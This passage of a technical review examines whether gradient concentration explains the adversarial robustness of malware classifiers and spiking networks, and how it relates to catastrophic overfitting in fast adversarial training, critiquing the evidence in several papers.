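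One app in the test set secretly sent text messages to premium-rate numbers. For this app, the RBF classifier's ten most influential features each received between 3.5% and 10.4% of the total attribution, while Sec-SVM's top ten each received about 3.5%. E1 was 0.46 for the RBF classifier and 0.73 for Sec-SVM. Evading Sec-SVM took 31 added features, considerably more than evading the RBF classifier. For a second app, the E1 scores were close, at 0.61 and 0.63, and so were the numbers of added features needed for evasion, at 31 and 39.

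To test the link more widely, they gave each of 100 malware apps a robustness score, calculated by averaging e^(−loss) under attack over the attack budgets. They then correlated these scores with evenness. The table gives the Pearson correlations for E1 and Integrated Gradients.

| Classifier | Drebin data | Tesseract data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
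| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| RBF SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

All the correlations are positive, but the one for ridge regression on Tesseract could easily be due to chance. Its p-value is only below 0.1, although the paper's text states that every p-value is below 0.01.

The raw gradient was a much worse predictor. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every app, so the gradient's evenness cannot explain why some apps are harder to disguise than others. For the RBF classifier, the correlation with E1 was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract, where apps with more concentrated gradients were harder to disguise. The correlation with E2 also changed from positive on Drebin to negative on Tesseract.

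Attributions predict robustness better than gradients here, which is odd because Gradient*Input is zero for every feature absent from the original app, and this attacker can only add features. With a linear classifier, adding a given feature lowers the score by the same amount in any app, so apps differ in robustness mainly because they start from different scores. Many suspicious features of similar weight add up to a high score, while a few large weights of opposite sign partly cancel. Evenly spread attributions may therefore just indicate a high starting score, and only a comparison of apps with equal scores could show whether evenness adds any predictive value.

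Comparing classifiers addresses the question more directly. On both collections, the average detection rate under attack rose with the evenness of Gradient*Input and Integrated Gradients, with most p-values below 0.01. The evenness of the raw gradient again showed little connection with detection, even though Sec-SVM evens out the weights that make up its gradient. One possible reason is that the evenness measures ignore signs, while an attacker who adds features benefits only from negative weights. The comparison covers only five kinds of classifier, one of them designed to have even weights. Melis and colleagues restrict their measures to sparse attacks on binary features.

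### Training spiking networks for sparse gradients

Under an l-infinity bound, the linear theory predicts that a classifier with a concentrated gradient is less vulnerable than one with a spread-out gradient of the same l2 norm. Liu and colleagues proved a theorem for spiking networks that relates the gap between adversarial and random vulnerability to the number of non-zero gradient entries. They also trained spiking networks to encourage sparse gradients, then attacked the networks.

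Their penalty is the l1 norm of the gradient of f_y, the probability of the correct class when compared only with its strongest rival. Differentiating this norm exactly requires a second backpropagation, which made their networks impossible to train. They estimated it from two evaluations of the network instead:

‖∇f_y‖₁ ≈ |f_y(x + h · sign(∇f_y)) − f_y(x)| / h

with h = 0.01. The shifted picture is the result of one FGSM step on f_y, in the direction that makes the correct class more likely. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the step is 2.6/255, a little more than the 2/255 they used for adversarial training. Liu and colleagues stress that the shifted picture serves only to estimate a slope, but the penalty still has a good deal in common with one-step adversarial training.

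The table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 for a spiking version of WideResNet-16, a common convolutional design. All attacks used ε = 8/255. AutoPGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50 | AutoPGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.89 | 5.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 90.97 | 33.49 | 14.62 | 9.13 |
| gradient penalty | 86.57 | 34.79 | 11.70 | 8.25 |
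| both | 85.63 | 48.47 | 36.74 | 29.03 |

The penalty alone gave about as much robustness as adversarial training but lowered clean accuracy by 7.3 points instead of 2.9. Combining the two was far more robust than using either alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD-50 from about 8% to 18% and lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 60%. On CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with a camera that registers changes in brightness, the penalty alone raised accuracy under PGD-50 from 4.4% to 27.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 points.

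These comparisons somewhat favour the penalty, because the adversarially trained networks were trained on attacks of 2/255 but tested on attacks of 8/255. Training on larger attacks would probably also have raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy. A fair comparison for the combined method would therefore be an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of about 86%, which Liu and colleagues did not include.

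It is also doubtful that sparsity caused the gains, because shrinking the whole gradient lowers the l1 norm too. As Liu and colleagues increased the penalty, the l1 and l2 norms both fell substantially. Their evidence for sparsity is heatmaps and a histogram in which the gradient entries cluster more tightly around zero, but a histogram also narrows when every entry shrinks by the same factor.

Their test with random noise suggests that the size of the gradient matters a great deal. When they changed every coordinate of the CIFAR-10 images by a random amount of up to 0.1, the ordinary network classified 67.5% correctly and the network with the penalty 86.3%. To first order, the effect of such noise depends only on the gradient's l2 norm, which concentration alone would not have lowered. The improvement therefore suggests that the network with the penalty has a smaller gradient, although the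 linear approximation is less reliable for noise this large.

### Networks with naturally sparse gradients

Some spiking networks seem to have sparse gradients without any special training. Luu (2025), in *Accuracy-Robustness Trade Off via Spiking Neural Network Gradient Sparsity Trail*, trained SEW-ResNets, which are spiking residual networks, with no defence. The table compares the deepest one with published figures for a spiking WideResNet-16 defended by regularised adversarial training, which also limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change. Accuracies are in per cent and ε is 8/255.

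| Dataset and network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SEW-ResNet50, undefended | 73.34 | 51.09 | 40.55 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16, defended | 92.69 | 50.78 | 22.71 |
| CIFAR-100, SEW-ResNet50, undefended | 38.91 | 21.27 | 16.03 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-16, defended | 69.32 | 28.08 | 11.31 |

The undefended network did better under PGD on both datasets, but its clean accuracy was 19 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 30 points lower on CIFAR-100. The rows also differ in architecture and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. Spiking-ResNet, another residual design that Luu trained without a defence, did not show the same resistance, and the accuracy of its deepest version fell from 20.56% to 2.44% under PGD on CIFAR-100.

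Luu attributes the difference to sparse gradients inside the residual blocks of SEW-ResNet, where sparsity ranged from 29% at the spiking neurons to 38% at the max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each group. These figures describe the gradients at individual operations within the network and don't measure how evenly the gradient spreads over the pixels, which is what matters to an attacker.

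Replacing max pooling with average pooling made the gradients denser, raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. Luu interprets this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness governed by sparsity. In the ordinary networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested, however, average pooling was associated with better robustness. A max-pooling layer passes the gradient back only through the largest input in each window, so replacing it may simply have given the attacker a more useful gradient.

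### Could gradient masking explain the gains?

Spiking networks are unusually prone to gradient masking, because their computed gradients depend on the choice of surrogate derivative. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time in a quantity called the membrane potential and fires when the potential crosses a threshold. Luu uses the surrogate

a / (2 · (1 + (πax/2)²))

where x is the distance of the potential from the threshold and a sets the sharpness. With a = 2, the derivative is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 one unit away. With a = 10, it is 5 at the threshold and 0.02 one unit away. A sharper surrogate therefore routes the gradient through fewer neurons, although the network's predictions stay exactly the same.

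The choice of surrogate gradient has a large effect on attack success. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), the success rate of FGSM against a single CIFAR-10 network ranged from 21% to 85%, depending on the attacker's surrogate. The best results came from a surrogate whose width follows the spread of the membrane potentials in the network under attack. Against an adversarially trained network, PGD succeeded 62% of the time with this surrogate and 28% with the one used in training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) suggests that earlier claims that spiking networks are more robust than ordinary ones rested partly on attacks that reused the training surrogate.

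Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, worked out how to choose the sharpness. They measured vanishing by the area under the surrogate between −|x| and |x|. The total area is 1, so a value near 1 means that almost none of the derivative remains beyond that distance. They proved that the average of this quantity stays below a chosen level if the sharpness is at most a constant divided by the average distance from the threshold. During an attack, their method tracks this distance for every neuron and time step and makes each surrogate as sharp, and hence as accurate, as the limit on vanishing allows.

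They tested the method on networks trained with several kinds of adversarial training, including one combined with Liu and colleagues' gradient penalty, and concluded that researchers had significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. Even with the better surrogates, PGD and AutoPGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, so they also designed an attack that adapts its step size to each coordinate. Luu's experiments used seven steps of PGD, which is a weak test by this standard.

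Luu used FGSM and PGD with one surrogate, and suspects that masking affected the results. The gradient's norm was normal, which rules out a vanishing gradient but not a misleading one. The defended WideResNet-16 in Luu's comparison had a published CIFAR-10 accuracy of 22.71% under seven steps of PGD. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the defence and attacked it with several surrogates, accuracy was 10.52% after ten steps and 4.33% after fifty. The undefended SEW-ResNet50's 40.55% could also fall under a stronger attack, so it is not reliable evidence that natural sparsity protects a network.

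Liu and colleagues checked their own networks more thoroughly. They counted an attack as successful if it fooled the network with any of several surrogates, and in another test they tried 30 widths of one surrogate. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a smaller spiking network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD.

| Surrogates used in the attack | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with gradient penalty |
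|---|---|---|
| the one used in training | 21.32 | 33.67 |
| several shapes | 18.18 | 30.54 |
| 30 widths | 16.16 | 27.06 |

The stronger attacks lowered both columns by similar amounts, and the penalty still had an advantage of about 11 points. Masking that depends on the surrogate's width can therefore explain only a small part of that advantage.

Attacks without access to the network's gradients give a less clear result. For the WideResNet-16, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD-50 by 22 points when the attacker knew the network and by 8 points when the attacker did not. Attackers who did not know the network did less damage to every network tested, so the results do not show the reversal that Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of gradient masking. The smaller gain is consistent with some gradient masking, but a weaker attack also leaves less room for improvement.

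Transferring adversarial examples from one network to another is a common way to check for masking, but it works poorly for spiking networks. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) found in *Attacking the Spike* that few adversarial examples transfer between spiking networks and other kinds of network, such as convolutional networks and vision transformers. A spiking network may therefore withstand examples made for a convolutional network even if its own gradients hide serious weaknesses. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* also uses Square Attack, which needs no surrogate.

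Some studies rely on a short list of warning signs for masked gradients. *MPD-SGR* (2025), which describes another defence based on surrogate gradients, reports that its networks pass three checks: iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, attackers who know the network beat those who don't, and larger perturbations do more damage. These checks are useful mainly when a network fails them, because a network with partly masked gradients can pass all three. An attack that follows a poor gradient may still improve with more steps and a larger budget.

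A further defence shows how real robustness and masking can arise from the same change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, add a penalty whenever a neuron's membrane potential V comes within a margin δ of the threshold V_th:

average of max(0, δ − |V − V_th|)

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also make firing slightly random. If a disturbance of the potential is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it flips a neuron at the threshold half the time, a neuron one σ away 16% of the time and a neuron two σ away 2% of the time. Moving potentials away from the threshold therefore makes the network steadier. It also weakens the gradient the attacker uses, because the surrogate derivative peaks at the threshold. They describe the result as greater gradient sparsity and report much better robustness. However, their theoretical bound depends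 on the size of the gradient rather than its concentration, and the higher accuracy under gradient attacks could come from either the steadier network or the weaker gradient.

### Changing the size or the location of the gradient

Penalties on gradient size have a longer history than penalties that encourage sparsity. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2018) revived an older method that adds the squared l2 norm of the loss gradient to the training loss. Networks trained this way were more robust to FGSM and to adversarial examples transferred from other networks. The method improved robustness without aiming for sparsity, since an l2 penalty does not favor concentrated gradients.

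Later work often penalises the l1 norm of the gradient, which is the natural choice against l-infinity attacks. Finlay and Oberman (2021), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, penalised the l1 norm of the loss gradient, using the same kind of two-point estimate that Liu and colleagues later adopted for the probability f_y. The first method is called gradient regularisation and the second sparsity regularisation, but both penalise an l1 norm and can succeed by shrinking the gradient.

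Penalising the size of input gradients can make a network nearly as robust as adversarial training does, even on large photographs. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalised the gradient's norm on unaltered ImageNet pictures and reached 52% robust accuracy, against 56% for a leading method with three-step PGD, using 60% as much computation. The penalty worked well in vision transformers with smooth activation functions and much less well with ReLUs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient can jump at the border between two pieces, so a small gradient at the original picture is a poorer guide to the network's behaviour in the rest of the permitted region.

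In a separate experiment, they trained networks to place their gradients on the edges in each picture, without penalizing the norm, and robustness again improved considerably. This comes closest to testing the effect of the gradient's location, but the training may also have concentrated the gradient, since edges cover only part of most pictures, and it may have changed the norm even without a penalty. The result fits the earlier finding that robust networks have large gradients at informative pixels, but it doesn't show that a gradient on equally few pixels in arbitrary places would help.

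### What a fair test would hold fixed

The linear theory makes a precise prediction for such a test. With m for the score gap and h for its gradient, as before, the smallest l-infinity change that fools the classifier has size r ≈ m/‖h‖₁, so

log r ≈ log m − log ‖h‖₂ − ½ log PR1

where PR1 is that of h. Halving PR1 should therefore increase r by 41% if m and ‖h‖₂ stay the same. Under an l2 attack, PR1 should have no effect. A researcher could measure all four quantities for many pictures and check whether the coefficient of log PR1 is close to −½. A clearly different coefficient would mean that concentration goes together with something the linear theory leaves out, such as curvature.

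The gradient's norm is the most important quantity to control, because it can vary far more than PR1. The limits derived earlier from the Gini index cap the average PR1/d at 0.57 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.36 for adversarially trained ones. If those limits were the true values, concentration would increase r by only about 26%, equivalent to cutting the attacker's budget from 8/255 to 6.4/255. An ordinary network has almost no accuracy left under PGD at either budget, so most of the benefit of adversarial training must come from something other than concentration.

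Comparisons should also account for clean accuracy. A network that misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered pictures, as Luu's did on CIFAR-10, starts with a different set of correctly classified pictures than one that misclassifies 7%. Researchers can tune the competing training methods to equal clean accuracy, or compare r only on pictures that every network classifies correctly. The drawback of the second option is that the pictures a weak network gets right tend to be easy.

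Comparing pictures within a single network, as Melis and colleagues did with apps, holds the architecture and training fixed, but it doesn't show whether training for concentration would help. Testing that requires several networks with the same architecture and similar gradient norms but different PR1. An l1 penalty alone changes both PR1 and the norm, but penalizing PR1 or the Hoyer score while constraining the l2 norm could produce such networks.

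Finally, r has to be measured with attacks that work even when the gradient is misleading. For ordinary networks, AutoAttack with its query-based component is a reasonable minimum. For spiking networks, the attacker also needs surrogates fitted to each network and enough steps to converge. Without these precautions, a network with masked gradients could have a low PR1 and a high r without being robust, and would falsely count as evidence that concentration goes with robustness.

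## What happens to gradient concentration when fast adversarial training collapses?

Gradients appear to become more concentrated when fast adversarial training collapses. Mehouachi and Jabari found that PR, PR1 and the entropy gap all drop sharply at the onset of catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, and they argue that concentrated gradients cause the collapse under l-infinity attacks. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) had earlier attributed the collapse to coordinates where the gradient is almost zero. Both mechanisms require a curved loss, because on a linear loss the FGSM step is the best possible attack however uneven the gradient is.

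### The concentration hypothesis step by step

Mehouachi and Jabari's account of the collapse begins with a fall in PR1. This widens the sign angle between the gradient and its sign vector, because the cosine of that angle is √(PR1/d). For instance, if PR1/d falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the angle widens from 39° to 57°. Since PR1 determines the angle, the angle adds no separate evidence.

FGSM still moves every coordinate by ε. For the earlier CIFAR-10 gradient with 30 active coordinates, the other 3,042 also move by 8/255 and account for 99% of the squared length of the change. The full change has an l2 length of 1.74, compared with 0.17 if only the active coordinates moved. Mehouachi and Jabari treat PR1 as the gradient's effective dimension, and by that standard the l-infinity step is far too long for a concentrated gradient. The network then trains on one-step examples that no longer resemble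 those a multi-step attack would find, so it learns to resist FGSM but remains vulnerable to PGD.

The weak point in this argument is the idea that the sign step wastes its budget. An l-infinity bound limits each coordinate separately, so moving a flat coordinate doesn't reduce how far an active one can move. On a linear loss, PGD with enough steps would increase the loss no more than FGSM. PGD can do better only if the gradient changes along the way. Concentration could then make matters worse, because a highly concentrated gradient has many entries near zero, and a small change in the gradient can reverse their signs.

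The mathematics in the paper also depends on curvature. Mehouachi and Jabari describe the strongest perturbation as a fixed point: an attacker who computes the gradient at the perturbed image and builds a new attack step from it gets the same perturbation back. A single step lands close to this point if the gradient changes little within the permitted region. For l2 attacks, they prove that repeating the step converges when

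K = 2ε‖∇²ℓ‖ / ‖∇ℓ‖₂ < 1

where ∇²ℓ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For lp attacks with p above 2, the proof also requires every gradient entry to stay above some magnitude m. The constant then contains m^(q−3), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and this factor grows without limit as m approaches zero. Under an l-infinity bound the step is the sign function itself, which jumps at zero. Near-zero entries therefore undermine the guarantee. But a gradient with 3,072 entries almost always has some that are close to zero, so the guarantee can't distinguish a network on the verge of collapse from a healthy one.

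A fall in PR1 at a constant l2 norm would make the network less vulnerable to l-infinity attacks, at least to first order. So if PR1 falls as robustness collapses, either the size of the gradient or the curvature of the loss must also change.

### The measurements at the onset of collapse

Mehouachi and Jabari tracked PR, PR1 and the entropy gap while training a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, without weight decay, dropout or added noise. All three measures fell sharply at about the time accuracy under PGD-50 collapsed.

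The values appear only as curves in a figure. The size of the drop matters because a PR1/d of 0.5 would be unremarkable, while 0.05 would point to a small share of dominant pixels. The shaded bands around the curves show how much the measures vary between test images, not between training runs.

The supplement describes a more complicated pattern, in which PR1 rises moderately before the drop and rebounds after it. Mehouachi and Jabari report that this pattern recurred in several runs, but they call the analysis preliminary and ask for more experiments. Neither the rise nor the rebound follows from the hypothesis. The rise means that gradients became more even shortly before the collapse. If robust accuracy stayed near zero during the rebound, the collapsed state does not depend on PR1 staying low.

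According to the impact statement in the 2025 version of the paper, the measures "directly predict the onset" of catastrophic overfitting. To do so, they would have to change before the network loses robustness and stay steady in runs that do not collapse. Curves that fall together with accuracy show only that the two drops coincide.

The other piece of evidence compares norms. With the same network, FGSM training at an l-infinity bound of 8/255 collapsed, while one-step l2 training at 32/255 remained stable under an l2 attack of the same size. But the two runs differ in the length of the perturbation as well as its shape, since the FGSM perturbation is 14 times as long in l2 norm. Matching that length would require an l2 bound of about 443/255. In the conference version of the work, *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari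 limit the observation to small perturbations. This agrees with the l2 collapses that de Jorge and colleagues saw at much larger bounds.

The gradient's norm also rose at the onset of collapse in the l-infinity run, but not in the l2 run. Mehouachi and Jabari plot both norms relative to their values after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), again without listing numbers. If the l2 norm grew by more than 41% while PR1 halved, the l1 norm would have risen, and the linear approximation would predict more damage from FGSM just as the network became almost immune to it. That would be clear evidence that the approximation no longer held in the FGSM direction. The published curves do not include the l1 norm, but anyone with access to the runs could easily add it.

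### What would make PR1 and the entropy gap fall together

When a few entries of a gradient grow and the rest stay the same, PR1 falls but the entropy gap normally rises, as it does between (3, 1, 1, 1) and (9, 1, 1, 1). The reported fall in both measures therefore needs a different explanation, and a rearranged formula for the gap helps to find one:

ΔH = Σ ρᵢ log|gᵢ| − (1/d) Σ log|gᵢ|

The first term depends mainly on the large entries, while very small entries greatly lower the second. If the smallest entries move closer in size to the rest, the second term rises and the gap shrinks. This change barely affects PR1, but PR1 falls if the largest entries also grow relative to the rest. Both measures therefore fall when the two changes happen together.

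For example, suppose a picture has an object in one half and a plain background in the other. Suppose also that all gradient entries are Gaussian and that, before the collapse, their standard deviation is 50 times as large on the object as in the background. The table compares this gradient with two possible later states.

| Standard deviation of the entries | PR1/d | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|
| before: half at 1, half at 0.02 | 0.33 | 2.57 |
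| background still quiet: 45% at 1, half at 0.02, 5% at 10 | 0.11 | 3.69 |
| background now active: 95% at 1, 5% at 10 | 0.22 | 1.37 |

If a few pixels become dominant and nothing else changes, PR1/d falls and the gap rises. The gap falls only in the last row, where the background has also become active. So if the published curves are right, the gradient at collapse both localises in a few pixels and appears in places where there was almost none before. A histogram of the log magnitudes just before and just after the onset would show directly whether this happens.

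Mehouachi and Jabari do not discuss this second change. They interpret the falling gap as something that accompanies concentration, and in their formula for choosing the attack norm, a lower PR1 and a smaller gap both favour a lower p.

### Does noise even out the gradient?

Researchers had long used random noise to delay catastrophic overfitting. Mehouachi and Jabari propose that this works because noise raises PR1, which brings the gradient closer to its sign vector. Their lemma concerns independent uniform noise between −M and M, added to every entry of the gradient.

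If an entry is larger than M in magnitude, the noise never changes its sign, and its average magnitude stays the same. If it is smaller, the noise sometimes carries it through zero, and its average magnitude becomes

(gᵢ² + M²) / (2M) = |gᵢ| + (M − |gᵢ|)² / (2M)

The l1 norm therefore grows, on average, only through entries smaller than M. The squared l2 norm grows by dM²/3 on average for any gradient. PR1 rises only if the small entries add enough to the l1 norm to outweigh the growth of the l2 norm, hence the condition κ > ν/3.

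With M = 0.01, the noise moves PR1 in opposite directions for the two CIFAR-10 gradients with an l2 norm of 1. The even gradient has no entry smaller than the noise, and its PR1 falls from 3,072 to about 2,790. In the gradient with 30 active coordinates, the 3,042 entries that were zero add about 15 to the l1 norm, and PR1 rises from 30 to about 390.

In the 2025 version of the lemma, weak enough noise raises the ratio of l1 to l2 norm for every gradient. This is wrong whenever the noise is weaker than the gradient's smallest entry, as the even gradient shows. The proof relied on a gain from entries smaller than the noise, and in that case there are none. The revised version corrects this, since such weak noise lowers the ratio.

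Noise does not improve the attack even when it raises PR1. In the example with 30 active coordinates, the magnitudes that appear in the other coordinates are noise with random signs. An FGSM step computed from the noisy gradient still moves the 30 active coordinates in the right direction and the others at random, so the predicted rise in the loss is 0.17 with or without the noise. The sign angle shrinks only because it is measured against a gradient that now contains the noise.

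In practice, moreover, the noise goes into the image. The gradient at a randomly shifted image x + η is approximately

∇ℓ(x + η) ≈ g + (∇²ℓ)η

The matrix of second derivatives mixes the coordinates, so input noise generally produces correlated noise in the gradient, which can be large at some pixels and absent at others. The lemma does not cover this case. It also does not cover regions where the loss is linear, in which the second derivatives are zero and input noise leaves the gradient unchanged.

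Input noise also changes the length of the perturbation. When FGSM takes a step of ε from a uniformly random start and clips the result, on average half of the coordinates end at the full distance ε and the rest end between 0 and ε. The typical l2 length is then √(2/3), or 82%, of the length without a random start. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this reduction is the main benefit of the random start and that the randomness itself is not important. But de Jorge and colleagues get good results with stronger noise and no clipping. With noise of up to 2ε, their typical perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as a plain FGSM step, so noise can't help only by shortening the perturbation.

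### ZeroGrad and the smallest gradient entries

Golgooni and colleagues start from the jump in the sign function at zero. A slight change in the weights can reverse the sign of an entry that is almost zero, and the training example then moves by 2ε at that pixel. They express this through the derivative of the training loss. If W stands for the weights, the FGSM example is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, W)). It depends on W too, so the full derivative has two parts:

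dℓ(x′, W)/dW = ∂ℓ/∂W + (∂x′/∂W) · ∇ₓℓ(x′, W)

Training software computes only ∂ℓ/∂W and treats x′ as fixed. The other part of the derivative, which accounts for how x′ changes with the weights, contains the derivative of the sign function, which is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is infinite. This part becomes infinite if some coordinate's gradient is zero at x, varies with the weights there, and is nonzero at x′. The two parts should cancel at a minimum of the loss, so Golgooni and colleagues infer that ∂ℓ/∂W, and therefore the weight update, can become huge as training approaches a minimum.

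This argument is a heuristic, not a proof. The training loss jumps where a sign flips, so its derivative need not be zero at a minimum, and ∂ℓ/∂W is finite for an ordinary network with finite weights. The argument is more convincing when applied to a finite change between updates. If half of the smallest 35% of entries change sign between two updates, the perturbation changes by an l2 length of 1.45, compared with its total length of 1.74. But this change affects the loss only if those coordinates have a noticeable gradient at x′, so the argument depends on curvature as much as the concentration hypothesis does.

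This account may also explain why the collapse usually comes after some epochs of successful training. Golgooni and colleagues point out that adversarially robust networks have sparser gradients, so more entries come close to zero as training proceeds. On this view, the sparsity that accompanies robustness also contributes to the collapse, so the two findings are compatible. Sparsity alone can't be sufficient, though, because networks trained with PGD also have sparse gradients and usually remain stable. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can correct a sign that was wrong at the start.

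To test the idea, Golgooni and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They measured how much three groups of weights changed in each epoch and found a large jump in the epoch of the collapse. The FGSM perturbations for a fixed batch of images also changed abruptly at that point. In a second run, they ignored the smallest 35% of each image's gradient entries, and the perturbations changed smoothly throughout. But that run did not collapse, so the smooth change may be a result of the stability rather than its cause. Similarly, *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the average gradient norm in a fixed batch of 256 training images rose sharply as accuracy under PGD-20 collapsed, and that training began to fluctuate wildly.

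If large weight updates cause the collapse, capping them should prevent it. Golgooni and colleagues tried this with three random seeds per setting. A cap of 0.06 gave a stable robust accuracy of 45.48%, but clean accuracy was only 69.04%, compared with about 82% for their main method. With a looser cap of 0.10, robust accuracy averaged 31.11% with a standard deviation of 22 points, as would be expected if one of the three runs ended near zero. These results are consistent with large updates causing the collapse, but a tight cap also slows training and may simply postpone the collapse.

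### Which signs go wrong

In a more direct test, Golgooni and colleagues compared the signs of FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations on the same network, one epoch before and one epoch after a collapse. The signs differed at 17.58% of coordinates before the collapse and at 48.53% after, close to the 50% expected by chance. This agrees with the last step in the concentration hypothesis, in which the one-step example stops resembling a multi-step one.

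They also repeated the count without the smallest 40% of gradient entries. Sign differences among the remaining entries made up 6.49% of all coordinates before the collapse and 28.66% after it. From these figures one can calculate how often the signs differ among small entries and among large ones.

| Gradient entries | Signs differ, before | Signs differ, after |
|---|---|---|
| smallest 40% | 27.7% | 49.7% |
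| largest 60% | 10.8% | 47.8% |

Before the collapse, small entries were about two and a half times as likely as larger ones to have the wrong sign, as *ZeroGrad* predicts. After it, the larger entries were almost as unreliable as the small ones. The failure therefore extends well beyond coordinates with almost no gradient, so both explanations have trouble accounting for the collapsed state. A few dominant coordinates could still have the right sign, since the largest 60% of entries includes more than 1,800 coordinates. Weighting each sign disagreement by the size of the gradient entry would show whether they do.

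Golgooni and colleagues devised a second method, MultiGrad, which computes the gradient at several random points around the image and changes only the coordinates where its sign is the same at all of them. With three points, MultiGrad's disagreement with PGD rose only from 11.48% to 12.82% of all coordinates at the collapse, which they take as evidence that MultiGrad resembles PGD. But if every sign were an independent coin toss, the disagreement would be almost the same, at 12.5%, because the three points would agree at a quarter of the coordinates and half of those would differ from PGD.

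### How well zeroing the small entries works

ZeroGrad, the simpler of the two methods, adds one step to FGSM training with a random start. Before taking the sign, it sets a fixed share of each image's gradient entries to zero, choosing those smallest in magnitude. Those coordinates keep their random starting values, and the others move to the edge of the permitted range. The attack loses little strength. In a Gaussian gradient, the smallest 35% of entries hold only about 10% of the l1 norm. Mehouachi and Jabari's attack does the opposite, adding a small constant to every magnitude so that none is exactly zero.

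The table shows accuracy in per cent under PGD-50 with ten restarts at ε = 8/255. The share of zeroed entries is in brackets. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | FGSM with random start | ZeroGrad | MultiGrad | Ten-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.10 | 47.55 (35%) | 47.85 | 50.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.78 | 25.08 (45%) | 25.31 | 26.79 |
| SVHN | 38.73 | 39.42 (70%) | 43.66 | 52.08 |

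These results for FGSM with a random start used step sizes that avoided the collapse. On CIFAR-100, increasing the step from ε to 1.25ε reduced its robust accuracy to zero, while ZeroGrad remained stable with a step of 2ε. ZeroGrad's advantage in accuracy is less certain. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it reached 43.48%, against a published 43.21% for FGSM with a random start. On SVHN, ZeroGrad's accuracy fell from 39.42% under PGD-50 to 30.07% under AutoAttack, a large enough gap to suggest some gradient masking.

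Zeroing entries also makes the perturbation smaller, which might be enough to explain the benefit. Golgooni and colleagues therefore compared ZeroGrad with FGSM at reduced step sizes. By the end of training, ZeroGrad changed each pixel value by 6.49/255 on average, compared with 5.95/255 for FGSM with a step of ε and 6.78/255 with a step of 1.25ε. Robust accuracy was about two percentage points higher with ZeroGrad than with FGSM at either step size. But those FGSM runs did not collapse, so ZeroGrad might still prevent collapse by making the perturbation smaller.

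The share of entries that must be zeroed is larger for longer training and wider networks, and twice as large for SVHN as for CIFAR-10. Golgooni and colleagues suspect that SVHN requires more zeroing because much of a house-number photograph is background, where gradients are small. In another experiment, they trained on CIFAR-10 with 25% of the entries zeroed until the network collapsed, then returned to the checkpoint just before the collapse and continued with 45%. Training ran past 100 epochs without another collapse. Since the weights at the restart were the same, the change in the attack probably prevented a second collapse, although a control run restarted with 25% would have made this more certain.

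At ε = 16/255, zeroing the small gradient entries no longer prevents the collapse by itself. ZeroGrad avoided it only when the step size was also cut from 2ε to 1.5ε and 60% of the entries were zeroed, and it reached just 19.29% robust accuracy. MultiGrad collapsed at its full step size. Near-zero entries may well contribute to the collapse at the usual bound, but at larger bounds the larger entries evidently contribute too.

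## Does choosing the attack norm by concentration prevent the collapse?

Choosing the attack norm by concentration has prevented the collapse in most published runs. Mehouachi and Jabari replace the FGSM step with an lp step and calculate p from each gradient's PR1 and entropy gap. Lowering p changes the perturbation's direction and shortens it. For typical gradients, the shortening is noticeable but the direction hardly changes. A shorter FGSM step can avoid catastrophic overfitting by itself, and their experiments do not separate the effect of length from that of direction.

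### From the l2 step to FGSM

On a linear loss, the largest rise under an lp bound of ε is ε‖g‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before. A change δ reaches this maximum only if every |δᵢ|ᵖ is proportional to |gᵢ|^q, which makes |δᵢ| proportional to |gᵢ|^(q/p). Since q/p equals q − 1, scaling the change to an lp norm of ε gives

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

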